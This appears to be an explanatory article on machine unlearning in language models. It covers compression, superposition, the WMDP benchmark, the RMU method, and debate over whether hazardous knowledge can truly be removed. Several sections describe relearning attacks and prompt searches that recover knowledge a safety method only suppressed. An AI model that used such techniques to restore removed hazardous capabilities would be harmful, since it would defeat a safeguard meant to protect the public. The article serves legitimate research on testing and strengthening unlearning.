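# Compression limits on removing specific knowledge from trained neural networks

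## How neural networks store knowledge and what removing it means

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained neural network so that it lacks some chosen knowledge or ability but keeps the rest. Some people want to remove private data or copyrighted books from language models (the networks behind chatbots), and more recently others have worried that these models could help someone build a weapon. Training spreads what a network learns across numbers that each serve many purposes, so there is no separate entry to delete as there would be in a database. Some researchers argue that this compressed, shared storage limits how cleanly anyone can remove one piece of knowledge.

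### Weights, activations and training

A neural network takes in text or an image as a list of numbers and processes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of stored numbers, sums the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The stored numbers are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The lists that the layers compute are its activations, which differ for every input. The network's lasting knowledge is therefore stored in the weights and shows up in the activations only when a relevant input arrives. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, describe large language models as networks with billions of parameters that predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

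Training begins with random weights. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula called the loss then measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next. The training program computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. No one chooses where a fact should go, and nothing in the procedure keeps the weights that help with sentences about chemistry apart from those that help with sentences about cooking.

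Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, more selective set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Researchers on unlearning use it both to remove knowledge and to check whether the knowledge is gone. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that fine-tuning can either elicit an ability the model already had in latent form or teach one it lacked. Test scores taken before fine-tuning may not distinguish these cases, since a model with a latent ability can do as badly as a model with none.

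### Prediction as compression

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a token given probability p has a loss of −log2 p bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has a loss of 0. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4 have a total loss of 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 7 bits.

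These are the same bits that measure computer storage. A standard technique called arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress a text into a file of almost exactly that length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides that slice the same way, and repeats until the text ends. The file is a binary number that identifies the final slice. In the example, that slice is 1/128 wide, so identifying it takes about seven binary digits. Anyone with the same model can use the file to retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly.

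Lowering the training loss and shortening this file are thus the same objective, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues stress in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress fragments of photographs to 43.4 percent of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3 percent.

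Those percentages leave out the size of the model, though, which a reader needs to decode the file. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its original size. Delétang and colleagues also count the weights, at two bytes each, and get a total of about fourteen times the original gigabyte.

The minimum description length principle (MDL) puts both costs on one bill. It prefers the model that gives the smallest sum

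L(model) + L(data given model),

where L is a length in bits, first of a description of the model and then of the data written out with the model's help. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with a curve through scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to write down. A curve that wriggles through every point leaves no errors, but it needs about as many coefficients as there are points. The smallest sum usually lies somewhere between, at a fairly simple curve with small errors.

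Ordinary network training lowers only the second term. But the number of weights is fixed, each weight can hold only so many bits (researchers have measured roughly how many), and a large model trains on far more text than it could store word for word. With these limits, a network predicts best by storing a regularity once and using it wherever it applies. A network that has learned the rule of addition needs no separate record of 17 + 25, so removing that one sum would mean adding an exception to the rule.

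Kolmogorov complexity is an idealised counterpart of MDL that allows every possible computer program instead of one particular kind of model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A million binary digits that repeat 01 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print "01" five hundred thousand times. For a million digits from tosses of a fair coin, with overwhelming probability no program does much better than quoting the digits in full, so the complexity is about a million bits. A long run of digits of π looks random but has low complexity, because a short program can generate it.

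The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. It measures how much more information is needed to produce x once y is known. If x is the coin-toss string and y is the same string backwards, K(x) is about a million bits but K(x|y) is tiny, because "reverse the input" is a short instruction.

Grünwald explains that the choice of programming language changes the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This constant makes little difference for long strings but may matter a lot for short ones. Grünwald also explains that no program can find the shortest program for every string. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore used in proofs and thought experiments, while measurements have to rely on code lengths under a particular model.

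### More features than dimensions

Description length measures how many bits a network holds, but not how a layer arranges them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of that arrangement. It treats a feature, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a picture or of a famous person's name in a text, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If a layer has two activations, that space is a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

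An example with three features in two dimensions shows how this works. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are at 120 degrees to one another. The overlap between any two (their dot product) is cos 120° = −1/2. If only the first feature is present, the layer's activation is the first arrow, and measuring it along each of the three arrows gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU, a common non-linear function, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the correct result of 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are present, the measurements are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features come through at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every measurement is zero.

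So the scheme helps only if features are rare. If each of three features appears independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more coincide in about three inputs out of ten thousand, and the network can store the third with little interference. When features were common, the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained gave the most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the others, but they packed in more when features were rare. For three equally rare and equally important features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle.

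Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more arrows than dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) quote a theorem that among ν arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))). For three arrows in two dimensions, this minimum is 1/2, which is the overlap in the triangle. When ν is much larger than m, the minimum approaches 1/√m, or 1/64 for a layer of 4,096 dimensions. Wide layers can therefore hold many features that disturb one another only slightly.

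Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results from toy models carry over to real networks. Liu, Liu and Gore partly answered this question by examining four families of openly available language models, and they found strong superposition in all of them. This is perhaps unsurprising, because such models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. However, their analysis covers how models represent tokens, and does not establish that facts and skills overlap in the same way. Researchers use the term entanglement for cases where the knowledge to be removed shares structure in a network with the knowledge to be kept. In those cases, a change along the direction that represents one piece of knowledge also alters others whose directions partly align with it.

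### What people ask to have removed

The oldest kind of removal request concerns particular training records. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) traces the field to privacy regulation and the need to remove specific examples from systems already in use. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict standard for this case, under which unlearning is exact if its resulting weights have the same probability distribution as those from retraining on the remaining data. The standard uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end in different weights. Retraining from scratch trivially meets this standard but takes too much compute to repeat for every request, so most work on large models uses approximate methods.

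Someone may instead want to remove a single fact, whichever documents it came from. This is harder to define than it sounds. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask in *Position* whether a model that has lost the fact that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Knowledge editing, a related practice, changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact or a few, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. Editing replaces an association. As Xu and colleagues note, it supports a claim of removal only to the extent that somebody has tested for traces of the old association.

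Safety researchers mostly want to remove a capability, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon. They seldom know which training records produced it, since a capability may draw on thousands of individually harmless documents. Deciding what the capability includes is also a matter of policy. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should lose only the step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. They also imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematical problems. Even if a developer stopped it from answering those problems, it might still solve many others using what it had learned from the solutions.

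Yoon and colleagues conclude that "unlearning" should refer only to the removal of training records, and that the other tasks should have different names. They have a point, because success at one of these tasks can be failure at another. A model retrained without a certain article may still predict some of its contents correctly, so a model that refuses every question on the subject appears to have forgotten more than the retrained one but matches it less well. The safety literature nevertheless applies the word to all of these tasks.

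### How researchers remove knowledge and test the result

Any removal method needs a forget set of examples that represent what should be removed and a retain set of examples that represent what should be kept. In privacy work, the two sets together make up the training data. In work on capabilities, they are curated samples that need not come from the training data, as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) explains. Success then means that the resulting model resembles an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

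Most real models have no oracle, because building one would require sifting the whole training corpus and repeating the full training run. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using fictitious authors. The researchers had GPT-4 write twenty questions and answers about each of 200 such authors, then fine-tuned models on the result. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since these authors appear nowhere else, the researchers know exactly where the knowledge came from, and they can produce the oracle with little compute by leaving the chosen authors out of the fine-tuning.

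Dangerous knowledge does not allow such a tidy set-up. It is commonly measured with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The final version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions (the first had 4,157) on biology, computer security and chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. Publishing a test of truly dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so the questions instead cover its precursors, its components and related knowledge, and experts removed anything that seemed sensitive. The researchers withheld 122 of the sensitive biology questions and found that a model's accuracy on them was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has that knowledge, since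 a model may know the parts and still be unable to put them together.

Two methods recur in the literature. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, usually alongside ordinary training on the retain set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the benchmark, pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a fixed random direction while keeping activations on the retain set close to their original values.

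On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, not far above guessing. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. Within MMLU, accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell steeply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target. This may be partly because the retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave the method no examples of harmless virology to preserve.

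It is less clear whether the knowledge had left the weights. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would draw out the answers failed after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. Yet RMU had altered only three layers, and the team acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates" knowledge more than it removes it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide unlearning methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that aim to suppress its effects on behaviour.

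Researchers commonly use a relearning test to tell removal from suppression. They fine-tune the supposedly cleaned model on the removed subject and measure how quickly the knowledge returns, if possible comparing it with an oracle, a model learning the subject for the first time. Lee and colleagues repeat the fine-tuning at several learning rates (which set the size of each change to the weights) and use the highest score, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. A model that recovers much faster than the oracle has probably kept something, though what it kept is open to dispute.

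Neural networks store knowledge in compressed form, with different pieces of knowledge sharing the same weights. It is therefore unclear whether a hazardous piece of knowledge can be removed while leaving the rest intact. The answer may depend on whether the question is if there are weights that lack only that knowledge, if removing it must damage the rest, what resources removal requires, or if any test could confirm the removal.

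## The view that compression makes clean removal impossible

Bruce W. Lee, lead author of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, makes the fullest case that compressed storage defeats unlearning. He makes it in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay that he published some months after the paper and describes as intuition-heavy. Lee had hoped that unlearning would work. If a model robustly lacks the details it would need to cause harm, its developer can argue that it is safe without first showing that its goals are good.

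### Lee's argument

Lee thinks that much of the field assumes, without noticing, that people can partly reverse what training has built and target one capability with far less work than retraining would take. Researchers assume this even though none of them believes that a network keeps each capability in its own removable block. Lee thinks the assumption is a mistake because training does not sort weights by capability.

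He loosely compares a trained network to a set of sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some unknown quantity. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and gets 63 heads. Any particular sequence with 63 heads has probability p^63 × (1 − p)^37, where p is the coin's chance of landing heads. The order of the tosses therefore adds no information about p, so anyone estimating p can keep the count and throw the sequence away.

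The count also supports predictions that nobody wrote down. The estimated probability is 0.63 for heads on the next toss and 0.63³, or about 0.25, for three heads in a row. Suppose someone wants to remove the ability to predict runs of three but keep the ability to predict single tosses. Runs have no separate entry to delete, and changing the count spoils both predictions. On Lee's account, a capability is like the prediction about runs in that it follows from structure the network built for prediction in general, so removing it means rebuilding that structure.

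The coin example also shows that compression alone does not make removal hard. If a toss came up heads, we can remove it by subtracting it from the count, which leaves 62 heads in 99 tosses. Lee's conclusion therefore also requires either that the weights, unlike the count, are not a simple sum of contributions, or that the thing to remove is a capability rather than a record.

Lee uses the same picture to explain why supposedly removed capabilities return so quickly. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so he infers that they block the path from question to answer but leave the machinery behind it intact. Further training then restores the path, because that is the easiest change to make. His main evidence is an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained a model to imitate an oracle almost perfectly, yet the model still relearned the missing capability much faster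 than the oracle did. In a footnote, Lee writes that the claim that training restores the path has consistent empirical support, but that he has no formal argument for why it must be true. This is a large gap, because without such an argument the failure of present methods is only inductive evidence about untried methods.

Lee concludes that robust unlearning after training may be impossible, or at least impossible to do efficiently. He says existing methods don't work and adds, "I suspect that no method will." The search for an efficient, robust algorithm may be misguided, he argues, because the goal may be incoherent given how networks learn. He says two approaches do work. One is to keep the network from ever learning the capability. The other is to damage the network enough to destroy the relevant structure, then restore the wanted behaviour by distillation, which means training a model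 to imitate another model's outputs. Lee is also interested in training networks from the start so that capabilities can be removed later. He accepts that low-compute suppression may be good enough when the risk is less severe or the attacker less determined.

He allows one exception, for truly sparse and fully interpretable models at the scale of the best current systems. Some early evidence supports this exception. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most weights are zero. The researchers looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could still perform a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a comparable pretraining loss. However, the tasks were simple, far simpler than anything like weapons design.

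Being able to read a network also doesn't guarantee being able to remove specific knowledge from it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran standard unlearning methods on two-layer networks whose weights researchers can inspect directly, and examined how knowledge can persist through unlearning even in these networks.

### The argument in four premises

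Lee does not set his reasoning out formally. One way to do so is this:

1. Training favours short descriptions of the data.
2. Short descriptions reuse parts.
3. Nobody can cut a reused part without harming the other things that use it.
4. Hazardous knowledge consists of reused parts.

It follows that nobody can cut out hazardous knowledge without harming something else.

Premise 1 has a mathematical side and an empirical one. On the mathematical side, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision. Among all such networks that compute a function f, the one with the smallest weights has a total weight size that approaches K(f)/log2 K(f), in suitable units, as f grows more complex. Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Developers routinely use weight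 decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, so the theorem connects weight decay to short programs. But the theorem only describes the network with the smallest weights, and nobody has shown that training finds that network.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether real training behaves like this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. Each image offered three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that partly matched the answer, and a watermark that predicted the answer well but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. MDL predicts which clue a learner will use with a given amount of data. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and adds half a bit per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and adds a tenth of a bit. The shape rule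 gives the shorter total above 2,250 examples. The networks changed clues along the same path as an optimal compressor.

This supports premise 1 but complicates the step to premise 2. With enough data, a compressor will use complicated and highly specific rules, including memorised patterns. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so much of what they store may be special cases that share little with anything else.

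*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys theories that explain deep learning's success by a preference for simple models, and finds a gap between the simplicity they describe and the generalisation they are supposed to explain. I would not put much weight on this gap as an objection here, since premise 1 requires only that the preference exists.

Premise 2 is close to a mathematical truth about the shortest descriptions. If K sources of data share a mechanism, a network that represents it once instead of K times saves K − 1 copies. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, give this argument and then look for such reuse in models that write code. They used prompts in some programming languages to compute the change in a model's activations that corresponds to switching from one function to another. Adding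 that change to the activations for a prompt in a language they had left out generally made the model write the new function in that language. Fine-tuning models on an invented algorithm in Python alone also taught them to write it in other languages.

Good prediction does not guarantee reuse of this kind, though. Christensen and colleagues also trained two small networks on artificial data with a shared mechanism, and both reached about the same loss, so they compressed the data about equally well. Combined edits for function and language worked in 99 percent of trials on the network that could look back only eight tokens, but in only 9 percent on the one that could look back over the whole sequence. The researchers point out that the second network may have kept a reusable representation somewhere else.

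Premise 3 is true almost by definition if cutting a part means deleting it, but removing knowledge doesn't require deleting the shared part. An editor could remove only what leads from that part to the hazardous answer, or add an exception. An exception makes the description longer, which a compressor would avoid, but someone editing a finished network doesn't have to keep the description short. Lee would call the result suppression because the shared part survives. But an oracle model would also have that part if it had learned it from harmless data, so the part's survival alone doesn't show that removal failed.

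How much harm a cut does has to be measured, and it depends on how finely one cuts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits for six tasks in five language models and switched them off. When the circuits consisted of large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons), switching off a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A fine cut can therefore harm one task much more than others. But it can still miss most of what the model uses for that task, because the neurons that recurred across a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example.

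*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports premise 3 more directly, by varying entanglement while keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on retained knowledge as the least entangled models under two methods, but only 1.3 times as much under a third method. Sharing therefore does make removal more damaging, by an amount that depends on the method.

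Premise 4 is an empirical claim, plausible for broad skills but much weaker for specific details. Someone who can write secure code has to understand how attacks work, and much of what a vaccine researcher knows about viruses would also help a weapon maker. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats such dual-use knowledge as a main reason unlearning cannot be a complete safety measure. But a particular laboratory protocol or an unpublished gene sequence may have few other uses.

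### Other researchers for and against

Pratyush Maini, who led the work on the TOFU benchmark, shares Lee's view. Maini (2026) wrote on X that years of unlearning research had convinced him that fixes after training were a dead end. "Model learning is way too entangled," he said, and he too has turned to building removability into the model. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) take a milder view in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* They describe a network's memory as distributed over its parameters and think that erasure may become increasingly hard to achieve, but they do not call it impossible. There are also theorems along these lines, such as the proof in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) that unlearning from the forget set alone fails in general unless the learner has memorised enough of its data.

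Researchers who reject the view mostly accept that different knowledge shares structure within a network, but they blame unlearning methods for altering that shared structure. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, find the directions in a model's activations and gradients that are common across many inputs. They remove these directions before computing the weight update, so that the update targets what is specific to the unwanted knowledge. They report robust unlearning with little loss of general performance. *RepSelect* similarly argues that existing methods are harmful, and their effects easy to reverse, because they alter representations that the forget and retain data share. Sondej has commented that making updates more selective was "more fruitful than any other approach" he had tried.

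If this is right, premise 4 is too strong, because hazardous knowledge also has parts of its own. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that CIR made models more resistant to relearning, but some of the removed knowledge could still be recovered. Adding a method that targets the minor components of the representations reduced this recovery further, without retraining the model from scratch.

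Lee claims that robust removal requires sufficient damage, though he says damage alone is not enough. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, across several methods and model families, how concentrated a change was on the weights that matter for the forget set predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the change's overall size did. A random change, for example, can move the weights a long way and ruin the model without selectively removing anything. These results are consistent with Lee's claim, but they suggest that the amount of damage is the wrong thing to aim for.

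### Four claims about removal

People who say that clean removal is impossible may mean any of four things, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | No set of weights lacks the hazardous knowledge and keeps everything else | One such model, however expensive |
| Damage | Removing the hazardous knowledge must harm some of what was to be kept | A removal that leaves the rest intact |
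| Cost | Durable removal cannot be much cheaper than training a new model | A cheap method that resists relearning about as well as an oracle |
| Verification | No test can certify that the knowledge is gone | A test that reliably tells absent knowledge from hidden knowledge |

The existence claim implies the damage claim, since no removal method can produce weights that do not exist. The damage claim implies the existence claim only if it covers methods that use unlimited effort. If suitable weights do exist, retraining could in principle produce them, so the damage claim can then be true only of methods that start from the trained network and do much less than rebuild it. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a version of the damage claim for entangled concepts in image generators.

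Lee does not assert the existence claim, and his experiments count against it, because the oracle lacked the unwanted capability and kept the wanted ones. Harder cases remain open, such as the "derived capabilities" that Yoon and colleagues discuss. These are general skills that a model builds partly from the data it must later forget. If a model retrained without that data lacks the skill, then matching the oracle means losing the skill too. An oracle therefore disproves the existence claim only if it keeps every other capability.

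Lee also does not assert the damage claim, although he talks about damage. He means damage that occurs partway through the process and that distillation is supposed to repair. The four premises, if true, lead to the damage claim, but Lee's conclusion is about how much computation removal takes. To reach it, he also needs to show that no change requiring little computation will last unless the model is rebuilt, and that is close to the step for which he has no formal argument.

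He does make a claim about how much effort removal takes, but he states it in two ways that are not equivalent. He says no one can target a capability without effort proportional to retraining, but he also writes that the effort is proportional to how much structure has to change. These may amount to much the same thing for a broad skill, but removing a narrow one might require changing little structure and so could take little effort.

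On verification, he claims only that a model's outputs cannot show whether a capability is gone. He relies on relearning attacks to settle that question, so he must think some tests are informative. Aslam and colleagues come closer to the full verification claim when they note that benchmarks check for known weaknesses and give little assurance against better extraction methods in future. Relearning tests can also make the opposite error and suggest that removed knowledge remains. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, so knowledge that seems recovered may have been taught by the test itself.

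## The view that isolated facts can be removed but general skills cannot

Lee's argument applies best to knowledge that a network builds from shared parts. On a narrower view, it holds for general skills but not for isolated facts. Compression favours storing a shared rule, such as addition, only once. But an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's telephone number, can't be derived from anything else the network has stored, so it needs its own bits. If those bits serve no other purpose, someone could delete them without harming the rest.

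### Facts that need bits of their own

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on invented biographies that contain both kinds of knowledge. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Specifying one of 263 employers takes log2 263, or about 8 bits, and specifying one of 67,200 birth dates takes about 16. The five attributes take about 47 bits per person, and no code can use fewer on average. But everyone works in the city where their employer has its headquarters, so once a model has stored the 263 headquarters cities, it needs no more bits to store where each person works.

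Deleting a person's birth date from such a model need not affect anything else, but deleting their place of work achieves little because the model can still infer it from their employer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can often recover removed facts by this kind of reasoning.

The argument has a gap, though, because a fact can need its own bits without having its own weights. Suppose a network has to store two unrelated numbers, 5 and 3, and does so by storing their sum, 8, and their difference, 2. Each stored number depends on both facts, so setting the 8 to zero ruins both. Someone who knows the scheme can still replace the 5 with a 0 by changing the stored numbers to 3 and −3, which leaves the other fact intact. So for arbitrary facts, the claim that no weights exist that remove one fact and keep the rest looks false. Whether anyone can find those weights with little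 computation depends on how the network arranges its storage.

### Why an accurate learner memorises

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning can require memorising individual cases, even though a memorised case appears to teach the learner nothing general. Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, shown in close-up, in foliage or in flight. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. In any training set, some of the rare ones will appear exactly once.

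Suppose a training set of n pictures includes one odd-looking bird, and nothing else in the data would lead the learner to label it a bird. If similar pictures make up about 1/n of all pictures, memorising the label helps the learner classify the others and lowers the overall error by roughly 1/n. If similar pictures almost never recur, memorising it gains almost nothing. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise the useless labels to avoid missing the useful ones.

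Feldman's main theorem puts a price on not doing so. For each one-off example that a learner fails to fit, its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of an item and E is an average over the possible frequencies. In words, τ₁ is the average frequency of an item that turned up exactly once. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are one-offs. A learner that does not fit them well ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner, which itself has an error of about 15 percent when there are ten classes.

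The paper also defines memorisation in a way that suits unlearning. An example's score is the probability that a model trained on all the data labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. If these are 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.85. The model trained without the example is the oracle that unlearning tries to match. A high score means this oracle would probably get the example wrong, which gives anyone trying to remove the example a definite target.

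Memorised examples are less isolated than telephone numbers. Memorising an example of an unusual bird helps only because the learner then does better on similar birds, so forgetting it should make the learner worse at them. Removing memorised examples in bulk is riskier still, because *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) notes that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled ones.

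### How many bits a network can hold

Facts that need their own bits must share a model's limited capacity. To measure this capacity, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and no rule can compress it further. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequences with the model's help and subtracted that from the sequences' total bits. The difference is the amount of information the weights hold.

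As the number of training sequences grew, the amount of information the models stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, the equivalent of some 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

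Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter from their biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) later measured between 0.5 and 1 bit on random binary sequences in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reported about 0.78 on random labels. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the data and the training, so the figure of 3.6 does not apply to every model.

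Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute even the linear relation between facts and parameters, which they attribute to short training and limited tuning. In their experiments, the width a model needed to memorise N random facts grew only with the logarithm of N. However, they count the table that holds a vector for each entity separately, and this table grows with the number of facts. They also found that, as the view would predict, models needed less room when some facts followed from others, as "B borders A" follows from "A borders B".

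At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, that is about one five-hundredth of a bit per token, so the model has to rely on shared rules for most of its training text, as Lee's argument requires. But 29 billion bits could also hold about three billion facts of nine bits each, so large models have plenty of room for both shared rules and isolated facts.

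The measurements reveal less about where facts are stored. Nguyen and colleagues trained a one-layer model on one set of random sequences and then on another, and the model forgot the first set. When they restored the earlier weights of its MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately), the model again did better than chance on the first set. This shows that the MLP holds the memories, but not where in the MLP any one sequence is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each weight to 8 bits lost no capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. They infer that a model packs its knowledge very compactly across all its layers, which makes it doubtful that each fact has its own separate location.

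### Facts and skills in full-sized models

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tests the distinction on models that people use. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, about facts Li chose because a model cannot work them out. Many of the questions ask when an institution was founded. Even given that the year lies between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about nine bits.

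Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score on obscure facts rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounted for 91 percent of the variation. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no higher on these facts than older ones of the same size, within statistical error. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific reasoning, however, models of a fixed size gained about two points a month. Developers have therefore learned to fit more skill, but not more obscure facts, into the same number of weights.

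Facts about the same subject also seem to be somewhat separate. For well-known places and institutions, those with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73 percent of the time but the founding year only 47 percent. Li's explanation is that each fact has to appear often enough itself, however famous its subject.

These results are good evidence that facts and skills make different demands on a model's capacity, but weaker evidence that they occupy different weights. Li writes the number of parameters as a sum of those for facts, procedures and language, but this is only a way of dividing up the total, and the study did not look inside any model. The scores also predict a model's size only to within a factor of about three, and they understate the knowledge of models that often decline to answer.

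### Separating recitation from reasoning in the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of the network using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction. Near a minimum of the loss, a step of size s along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cs², so when curvature is high, even a small change does harm.

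For a single memorised text, some directions in weight space are very sharp, meaning that a slight change to the weights along them stops the model from reciting the text. Averaged over many texts, however, these directions are flatter than those that serve general mechanisms. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for 999 others, while another serves a general mechanism and has a curvature of 1 for all thousand. The first has an average curvature of 0.1 and the second has an average of 1. Sorting directions by average curvature should therefore put those used for general mechanisms at the top and those used for memorised texts at the bottom.

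The exact calculation is infeasible for a large model because a table of curvatures for every pair of 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix at a time and needs two much smaller tables. One records which activations tend to enter the matrix together, and the other records which gradients tend to occur together at its output. They filled in these tables from about 20 million tokens of text.

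Each table has main patterns, called eigenvectors, and each pattern's strength is given by its eigenvalue. Pairing an input pattern v with an output pattern u gives one component of the weight matrix, which responds to v by producing u. The whole matrix is a weighted sum of these components. A component's curvature is roughly the strength of v multiplied by the strength of u.

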